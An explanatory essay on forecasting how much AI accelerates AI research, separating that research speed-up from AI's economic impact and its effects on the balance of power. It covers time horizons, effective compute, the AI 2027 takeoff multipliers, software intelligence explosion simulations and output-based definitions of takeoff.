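# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, apart from its effects on the economy and the balance of power

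## Three different things a forecast of AI progress can measure

Forecasts of AI progress predict when AI systems will reach some high level of ability, often superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Many of these forecasts rely on a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, so better AI systems arrive sooner. Such a forecast can measure how much AI speeds up the research, how AI affects the economy, or which companies and states gain power from AI. A single date for "transformative AI" often leaves unclear which of these the forecaster meant.

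The research speed-up measures AI's effect on AI research. It is how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help than without it, if computing power stays fixed. A speed-up of 3 means one year of research with AI's help improves the software as much as three years without it.

### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

AI companies use compute, or computing power, to train and run models and to run experiments that test research ideas. Algorithmic progress, also called software progress, is improvement in the methods and data that turn compute into capability. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), defines it by the compute it saves. A new training method that reaches the same capability with half the compute counts as a twofold improvement.

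Effective compute combines the two sources of progress in one number:

effective compute = compute × efficiency gain from better algorithms

A company that doubles both its compute and its software efficiency has four times the effective compute. It can train a model that would have taken four times its original number of chips with the old methods. Because the factors multiply, one doubling from chips and one from software make two doublings of effective compute.

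The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Ho collected published estimates for the first and largest stage of training, which range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 per year. Ho's own best guess, counting all training, is a factor of about 10 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3 per year, based on the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Running costs and training costs can fall at different rates, so the two figures don't necessarily contradict each other.

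The multiplication is also less clean than it looks. Ho thinks that better data, more than cleverer algorithms, may account for most of the gain. And some methods save more compute the more of it a company uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper that Ho discusses, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore be a few old ideas that pay off more as companies buy more chips, and if compute stopped growing, that part of the gain would stop too. (The experiments were tiny. Their results reach the scale of modern training runs only by extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.)

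### Time horizon

Most AI benchmarks give a percentage score, which is hard to relate to anyone's work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation non-profit METR, proposed a more intuitive measure called the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of the successful attempts to get each task's length. It also runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the task's length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

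*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the November 2026 update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

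METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the hours in a time horizon measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of completing every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The comparison is with a person like a new hire, who has no knowledge of the project.

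The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. When METR researcher Ajeya Cotra revisited early forecasts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the newest model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's better professionals took the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

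### From faster tasks to shifts in power

A long time horizon is a fact about tasks. Several steps separate it from the things that people worry about or hope for:

faster tasks → faster researchers → faster algorithmic progress → faster capability growth → more economic output → shifts in power

People often take a gain at one step for an equal gain at the next. It usually isn't.

Researcher uplift is how many times faster people get their own work done because they use AI. If an engineer spends half the week writing code and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the week's work takes 55% of the time it used to, so the engineer is about 1.8 times faster overall. The overall gain is smaller than the coding gain because deciding what to build and talking to colleagues take as long as before. It is smaller still if checking the AI's code takes extra time.

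AI may not do real tasks as well as it does test tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly let a computer check the answer, and METR found that agents do worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios compare different sets of tasks, so they do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, but they do make it unsafe to infer from a benchmark how much AI helps a researcher. AI is particularly weak at judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

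Faster researchers speed up algorithmic progress only if nothing else holds it back. Experiments need compute, and a researcher who writes them twice as fast may wait longer for chips. Ideas may also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If a very large number of AI researchers replace people, someone or something also has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results, a problem Phil Trammell raises in a July 2026 report listed under Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

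Forecasters most easily confuse a research speed-up with an acceleration at the step from algorithms to capability. An acceleration is a faster pace of improvement from any cause. Suppose that compute and algorithmic efficiency each double every year, so that effective compute grows fourfold. If AI then makes algorithmic progress twice as fast, efficiency grows fourfold in a year and effective compute eightfold, which is three doublings a year instead of two. A research speed-up of 2 has produced an acceleration of 1.5. If compute also stops growing that year because there are no new chips, effective compute grows only fourfold, as before, and the speed-up of 2 produces no acceleration. There can also be an acceleration without a research speed-up, when a company buys more chips and its models improve faster with no help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic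 in October 2026* (2026) therefore had to estimate both how far the pace had risen and how much of the rise was due to AI.

Capability has no agreed unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmarks can rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another, since a small increase in score might reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. If so, the claim that "capabilities are improving twice as fast" means little without a specified scale. Effective compute and time horizon are both attempts at such a scale, and they may give different rates of improvement.

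The obstacles beyond capability are mostly outside the laboratory. Firms have to reorganise, regulators have to give permission, and much of the economy needs buildings and machines as well as thought. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that US factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. They doubt that AI will take as long, since software spreads over the internet and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

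Unlike the rest of the chain, power depends more on shares than on totals. If AI doubled every country's output, the balance of power between them might hardly change. And a state with much better cyberweapons could gain power over its rivals before economic output changed at all, so AI capability can affect power directly, without first affecting the economy.

### How the questions came apart

The idea of this feedback loop predates all of these measurements. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave it its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design machines better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that this would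 transform society, but his argument concerns only capability and does not depend on economic or military effects.

Good discussed the consequences of AI in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He expected efficient robots to cause unemployment, and suggested that the first American and Russian machines might decide to join into one, which could lead to world government. He also guessed at a date, 1978. The 1965 argument can't be used to estimate dates because it doesn't specify how long each round of redesign takes or how much improvement it brings.

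Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, separates two versions of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from a stated starting level to a much higher one. Capabilities takeoff is about how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and surpass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is about how long AI takes to go from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one, on the scale of the industrial revolution.

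Capabilities takeoff can be faster or slower than impact takeoff. Regulation and safety worries might keep very capable AI out of most workplaces for decades, so that a fast capabilities takeoff leads to a slow impact takeoff. Or firms might adopt each new generation of AI more quickly than the last, so that impact catches up quickly. Impact takeoff can also run at different speeds in the economy, in unemployment and in military power, because rules and scarce equipment constrain each to a different degree. Davidson thought impact was probably the more important question and the harder one to forecast. A fast takeoff also leaves less time for AI progress to spread, which raises the chance that one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others.

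The study mainly measures the years between when AI could readily take over a fifth of all cognitive tasks and when it could readily take over all of them. In the summary Open Philanthropy published, the model's median is about three years, ignoring any lag between developing an AI system and deploying it. This measure of capability still depends partly on economics, because Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020 and uses "readily" to mean that firms could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year.

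The model's mechanics mix the questions further. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years if only human investment drives it, and about 5 once AI automates part of the work. Automation in the model also improves hardware and raises economic output, which pays for bigger training runs. The 2.4-fold reduction therefore includes the effect of extra compute, which a research speed-up by definition leaves out. Economic output can also lag far behind capability. With physical capital and technology fixed, an unlimited supply of AI labour raises the model's world output only about fourfold.

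### One speed-up, two dates

An invented example shows how the confusion arises. Ana and Ben agree on everything about research. They think AI needs a 64-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or six doublings, before it can do nearly all intellectual work as well as an expert. They also think each doubling takes a year without AI's help and four months with it, so AI speeds up research by a factor of 3. Both assume that compute stays fixed. Starting from January 2027, they expect the expert-level system in January 2029.

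Ana calls that system transformative AI, and answers "2029". Ben uses the phrase for a world economy that grows ten times as fast as today's. He adds three years for firms and regulators to adapt and seven to build the robots, factories and power stations, so he answers "2039". Both expect the system itself in 2029, though an onlooker would think Ben was more sceptical about AI research. If the speed-up turned out to be 2, both dates would be a year later, while news about building permits would change only Ben's.

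Agreement on a date can mislead in the same way. Chloe uses the phrase as Ben does and also answers "2039". But she expects a speed-up factor of only 1.5, which puts the expert-level system in 2031, followed by eight years of adoption and building.

Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Slow adoption may explain part of this 69-year gap. The wording of the questions may explain another part, since answers in such surveys change a good deal with phrasing.

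Forecasters disagree about which of these to measure. Some want to estimate research speed on its own, by comparing progress with and without AI's help, and leave the economy and politics for later. Others think economic output is a better measure, because statistical offices already track it and it includes AI's effects outside the laboratory. Still others doubt that anyone can forecast research speed separately, since investors and governments decide how much compute researchers will have. Forecasters also disagree about how much a shortage of compute for experiments holds back faster researchers, whether AI already makes researchers much faster, and how much of the recent acceleration is due to AI. They disagree, too, about whether knowing the size of a research speed-up would help much in forecasting economic growth or the balance of power.

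## The view that research speed should be estimated on its own

The best reason to estimate research speed separately is that it could change before anything else does. An AI company might keep its strongest systems for its own research instead of selling them. In that case, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out, AI progress could accelerate before most of the world knew about it. Economic output might look normal for months, and anyone watching it for signs of a speed-up would find out only after much stronger systems had been built. Governments would then have little time to respond. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next one easier, "decades of progress could happen in years".

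A forecaster who asks only about software also has less to predict, because they can leave out chip factories, investors and regulators. Their estimate still works as a lower limit. If better software alone could bring three years of progress in one year, extra chips would only add to that.

The overall pace of AI progress can't replace a separate estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Sarma and colleagues note that more automation may be needed just to keep AI progress going at its current rate. An outsider would then see no acceleration and might wrongly conclude that AI wasn't helping.

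### A project with AI and the same project without it

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the estimates behind the scenario's final year. They focus on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to mass-produce.

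Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine two versions of the leading AI project, one that uses AI to speed up algorithmic progress as it normally would and one that is not allowed to. Neither version may increase its compute by more than about 1%, which is just enough to try out new algorithms. The research speed-up, which they call the AI R&D progress multiplier, is the number of weeks the version without AI would need to match one week of progress by the version with AI.

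The definition needs some extra rules, which Kokotajlo and Lifland admit are inelegant. The project without AI can't give up AI completely, because its researchers need models to run experiments on and also train new models on text written by older ones. The rules allow these "static" uses but forbid using AI to come up with ideas, to choose or carry out experiments, or to improve the training process.

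That line is hard to draw exactly. Some current training methods use one model to grade more of another model's answers than any human staff could. If the grader counts as a static use, the measured speed-up leaves out its contribution. If it doesn't, the project without AI might have to abandon the method, and the speed-up would look enormous.

The rule about staff is stranger. Every company's AI is compared with the same projected human workforce, regardless of whom the company actually employs. It is the workforce OpenBrain would have had if hiring had continued on its earlier trend with no automation.

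Suppose a company's researchers make progress ten times as fast with AI as they would alone. The company then fires most of them. AI does nearly all the work, so progress hardly slows, but without AI the remaining researchers would make progress perhaps a third as fast as the original staff would. Measured against them, the speed-up jumps from 10 to almost 30, although the AI hasn't changed. Using a projected workforce for the comparison prevents this. Kokotajlo and Lifland also hold compute fixed, because AIs can make better use of extra chips than human researchers can, so adding chips would raise the measured speed-up too. They acknowledge that the result doesn't describe any actual company's situation, but call this the least bad solution they have found.

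### From human-only years to calendar time

*Takeoff Forecast* divides progress toward superintelligence into four milestones. For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate the "human-only, software-only" time, which is how long human researchers with a fixed staff and a fixed supply of chips would take to reach the next milestone without help from the AI they had just built. They then use a multiplier to work out how much AI would shorten that time. The multiplier measures only AI's help, because the human-only time already includes the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

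| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (median) | Calendar years to the next milestone (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human coder, 30 times faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best human AI researcher, 30 times faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 | 0.3 |
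| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | – | – |

Take the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, and assume it is 4 human-only years wide. AI multiplies the speed of research by 5 at the start of the gap and by 25 at the end. In between, the multiplier rises exponentially, growing by about half with each human-only year of work completed. The first year's worth of research then takes 60 days, the second 40, the third 27 and the last 18. That makes 145 days, or 0.4 years. For a gap of H human-only years, with a multiplier that rises from a to b, the general formula is:

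calendar years = H ÷ ln(b/a) × (1/a − 1/b)

The published median of 0.3 years is a little shorter because it includes the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The formula matches the table for the two later gaps.

The early steps affect the length of the takeoff more than they seem to. Adding four human-only years to the first gap would lengthen the takeoff by about five months, while adding 95 years to the last gap would lengthen it by only two months, because by then, if the multipliers are right, the AI does centuries of human research in a year.

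The human-only years come partly from judgement and partly from a simple rule about diminishing returns. For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered whether a superhuman coder might need only new training exercises, which people could build in a few years, or a scientific breakthrough. For the second gap, they assumed that each doubling of total research effort improves AI researchers by a constant factor. In their example, it takes 10 years of effort to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and 15 years to build one as good as the best, so that jump multiplies the total effort by 1.5. They define the superintelligent AI researcher as two more such jumps ahead. Building it takes 15 × 1.5 × 1.5 years of effort, or about 34 in total, which is about 19 more than for the AI that matches the best researcher.

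### How much of the forecast is guesswork

Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the multiplier of 5 by listing ways research would speed up if coding took almost no effort. Researchers could try things with smaller experiments, catch bugs before wasting compute on them, and use all their chips for the most important project. Coding might become 100 times faster, but people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what the results meant. Multiplying the gains on the list gave 5.8, and they settled on 5, which they say is "just a guess".

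The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They decided this felt too high and relied on surveys instead. One estimate started with researchers who work 30 times faster with the same chips, so each has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. An informal poll of six AI safety researchers suggested that this shortage would slow them down a lot, which left a speed-up of 7 after some adjustment. Having 30 times as many researchers tripled that. Making all of them as good as the best multiplied the result by 2.5, based on the answers of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Finally, they roughly halved the total, to 26, because copies of one AI would share blind spots. A different survey gave 24, and they chose 25.

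The agreement between 24 and 26 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on the same factor of 2.5. To get from 25 to 250, they again used their friends' answers, this time about how much good researchers gain from choosing better experiments. They got 2,000 by extending the same reasoning to superintelligence.

For the last gap, the forecast's 80% interval on human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Even this range is too narrow, because the simulation treats the multipliers as known. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected a slower takeoff, with medians of about half a year for the first gap and a year for the second. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there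 isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, events that fill a year of the scenario take about a year and a half. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75% based on newer data.

These grades are of little use for judging research speed because they average predictions about benchmark scores, compute, company revenue and other things. Compute was mostly on schedule, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the research speed-up was behind. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025. They were comparing one estimate with another, since no one had measured the speed-up itself.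 The multipliers of 25 and above haven't been tested yet because they apply to a stage the world hasn't reached.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Tom Davidson's 2023 study of takeoff speeds let compute and investment grow. He and Tom Houlden later left both kinds of growth out of their simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. After that, the company's compute stays constant, but better software gives it more AI research labour, which improves the software further. The simulation assumes that nobody pauses the work to check its safety or get legal advice.

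Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute each contributed half of recent AI progress. With compute frozen, all progress has to come from software, so making three years of total progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

Three guesses drive most of the result:

- **The initial speed-up.** When the AI researchers start work, software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Most of the estimates that Forethought collected were higher, between 10 and 28. The authors chose a lower median to be cautious, and they note that weaker AI systems may already have made the easy improvements.
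- **The returns to research, r.** If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump. If it is below 1, progress slows. The range is 0.4 to 3.6 and the median is 1.2, though the evidence for any value of r is in dispute.
- **The distance to the limits of software.** No algorithm can run a top scientist's mind on a pocket calculator, so efficiency must stop improving somewhere. The authors put the limit 6 to 16 factors of ten away. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of ordinary progress.

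They estimate that distance in two parts, and say the second involves a fair amount of guesswork. First, AI training seems to use 100 to a million times as much computation as a human does in a lifetime of learning. Second, human learning could itself be much more efficient, since people live too briefly to take in much data and spend most of their lives on things other than AI research.

The simulation then counts doublings. Software recently doubled every 3 months, by their measure, so an initial speed-up of 8 cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. To get the length of each later doubling, they multiply the one before it by

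2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup>

where p measures how much it helps to add more researchers working in parallel. With the median values of 0.3 for p and 1.2 for r, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. But r falls as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there, and from that point each doubling takes longer. The median case is therefore a large jump, a mild further acceleration and a long slowdown.

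Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. They found a probability of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about 20% that at least ten years would. The probabilities of the same amounts of progress happening within four months were about 40% and 10%. Allowing time to retrain new models hardly changed the results. Another version, in which AI's help builds up gradually over five years, raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, but it also used more optimistic values for r and for the distance to the limits.

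The 60% estimate depends heavily on the guess for the initial speed-up. Six years of software progress in one year requires an average pace of six times the recent one, and the range for the initial speed-up already implies a chance of about 60% that progress starts out faster than that. Anyone who thinks an initial speed-up of 3 is more realistic will get a much lower probability from the same equations. The authors call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

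Davidson and Houlden's forecast is less extreme than *AI 2027*. They roughly calculate a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median. Forecasting experts in a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* were even more sceptical. They considered whether AI could soon make six years' progress in two, which is also three times the normal pace, and put the chance at only 18% even if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. The two results aren't directly comparable, since Davidson and Houlden start from fully automated research and rule out human delays.

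### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its old forecasts with the AI Futures Model, which covers the period from the present to superintelligence in three stages.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. This stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The forecasters originally estimated its date by extending METR's trend in time horizons and adjusting for compute, hiring and AI's help with research along the way. In the second stage, AI develops research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researchers. The final stage begins once AI does all the research. Each doubling of its abilities may then come faster than the last, or progress may stall until the company gets more compute.

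Unlike *Takeoff Forecast*, the new model lets compute grow and counts compute for experiments as an ingredient of software progress. It still treats the research speed-up as a separate quantity, which helped the forecasters find a mistake in their earlier timelines model. That model had implied that if AI permanently doubled research productivity, software would improve twice as fast forever, as though ideas never got harder to find. The new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier one. The forecasters attributed about two years of the largest estimated delay to AI's help having a smaller effect before coding was fully automated.

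The model leaves out AI's effects on hardware research, chip production and the rest of the economy, so Lifland adjusted its results by judgement to include them. The simulations gave a 26% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, which Lifland raised to 30%, and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three years, which Lifland raised to 60%. The adjustments were partly made because companies might also switch to research that needs less compute, but their sizes make sense given how long it takes to design and build chips. Automated chip-making can do little for a takeoff that lasts a few months and a lot for one that lasts three years. If Lifland is right, a forecast that ignores the economy is a reasonable approximation in the short run and becomes steadily less accurate over longer periods.

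The AI Futures Model's complexity is a weakness. It has 33 parameters, while the model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8. One of the 33 describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. Changing it can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and there is little evidence about the parameter's true value.

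The inputs have changed quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) switched to newer METR data. Kokotajlo shortened the estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

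By August they had lost some confidence in time horizons as a guide. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that no one knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at the leading companies work because of AI. (They also use a third method, based on AI companies' revenue.)

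An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, an excess that doubles every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the estimated date is May 2028.

The main weakness of this estimate is that the doubling time relies on surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, these figures mean that the excess over 1 doubled every two months. But the 1.25 was a median among people chosen because they used Anthropic's coding tool the most, and the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey, so the change of method could explain some of the rise. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* urges Anthropic to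 explain what it thinks the true figure is, and argues that ideally an outside party would run such surveys. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of 5 months partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both had the sense that the excess was doubling more slowly than the surveys implied.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The researchers concede that they may have unknowingly leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing some of the numbers.

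At the same time, they changed the model to include the time it takes to train a new AI before a software improvement can have any effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. They also made the forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecasts no longer account for whether governments will slow it down. On that condition, the median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The AI Futures Project published its next update in November 2026.

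### Can anyone estimate a world that doesn't exist?

Any estimate of the speedup depends on a comparison with research done without AI, which nobody will observe at a leading company because no such company will stop using AI for a year to see what happens. Even small experiments are becoming difficult. METR (2026) reported in February that many software developers had refused to join its latest productivity study because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the study probably underestimates the benefit.

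Asking people to imagine working without AI may not produce reliable answers. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about AI's effect on the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because its staff knew about earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

Another problem with the question is that people choose different tasks when they have AI, as METR (2026) explains in a note on task substitution. Suppose a researcher used to draw two charts a day and now has AI draw fifty. Drawing all fifty by hand would take weeks, so AI seems to save weeks of work. But it saves perhaps an hour on the original two, and the other 48 might add almost nothing. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid part of this difficulty by comparing algorithmic progress instead of hours worked, but someone still has to judge how much progress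 the researchers would have made without AI.

The usual reply is that people often estimate things they can't observe. Medical trials work even though a doctor never sees the same patient both with and without a drug. But a trial needs many patients, and there are only a few leading AI companies. A company could withhold AI from some teams or on some tasks, but ideas and code spread between teams, and a small trial would miss any effect that appears only when the whole company changes how it works.

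Without an experiment, a record of output can serve as indirect evidence. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa used standard economic models to estimate how much the extra code was worth to a researcher. Every model gave an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. The estimate depends on the assumption about code quality, which some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with. An uplift of 2 for researchers also doesn't mean that research as a whole goes twice as fast.

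In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue for combining many imperfect measures, because each can make up for the weaknesses of others. They would have companies record how researchers spend their time, how compute is divided between uses, and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of people. They would add staff surveys and trials that compare people with AI. If all these measures moved together, it would be hard to attribute the result to a flaw in any one of them. But companies hold most of this information and have commercial reasons not to share it.

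Another option is to change the baseline. Davidson and Houlden compare future software progress with its actual pace in 2020–2024, so at least one side of the comparison is on record. The drawback is that a real-world measurement would also include any speedup since 2024 that AI didn't cause. The ratio would therefore measure total acceleration, and someone would still have to work out AI's share of it.

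The indirect methods are reasonable while AI's contribution is modest. At a speed-up of 2, they compare one week of research with AI to two weeks without it, and some researchers still remember working without AI. But these methods are becoming less reliable. The AI Futures Model used to treat the current rate of progress as roughly what humans alone would achieve, and Lifland and colleagues dropped that shortcut in August 2026 because it was increasingly false. At a speed-up of 2,000, the comparison is between one week of AI research and 38 years of human research, and no record or trial could settle it. Kokotajlo and Lifland see a deeper problem at that level, which is that a superintelligence might make discoveries that humans never would, making the multiplier infinite. They say they aren't sure how to handle this.

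## The view that economic output is the better yardstick

Measuring a research speed-up requires comparing actual progress with the progress that would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. Economic output is easier to check. Statistical offices publish it every quarter, have no stake in any AI company, and measured it in much the same way before AI mattered. A company can train a model to do well on a benchmark, but it has to sell or build something to raise a country's measured output.

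Economic output also reflects obstacles that a test of a model leaves out. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Ars Technica reported in October 2026 on a study in which AI coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review became the bottleneck. A coding benchmark would have measured the extra code but not the wait for review.

Weak economic output may also be evidence of limits in the models themselves. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he argues that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive. He thinks people who expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work misunderstand what automating a job involves. If he is right, a forecaster who looks only at test scores will overestimate both what the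 models can do and how quickly firms will adopt them.

### A doubling in four years before a doubling in one

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the best-known definition of takeoff in terms of output. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast.

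Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fast compared with normal economic growth. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, about six times the usual rate. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries. Christiano's slow takeoff could easily fall into Bostrom's middle category of months or years.

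Christiano expected a slow takeoff because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, he argued, someone will build a very powerful one, which would already bring almost as much economic growth and military capability. His argument predicts that the economy will boom for some years before the most powerful systems arrive, and anyone can check whether it does.

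Those years might not feel slow. A calculation in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can do any work a human can and that its output triples every year. In the table, human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
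| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though growth looks normal in year 1 and reaches 50% three years later.

Tripling is close to the borderline. If AI output quadrupled every year, the first one-year doubling of total output would start when AI produced half as much as humans, and total output would have risen by only about 50% in the previous four years. That would count as a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew just as smoothly. So under these assumptions, whether a takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition depends mostly on whether AI output more than triples each year.

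AI Impacts searched historical estimates of economic output for anything faster than a slow takeoff. One dataset has two possible precedents, from around the time farming began, but its early figures mostly come from multiplying guesses about population by a constant income per person.

### Why impact may lag behind invention

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why economic output might change long after AI does. They distinguish three processes that move at different speeds: progress in methods, such as a more capable model; the development of applications, which are products that use those methods for a particular purpose; and diffusion, the spread of those products into use. AI changes the economy only through diffusion.

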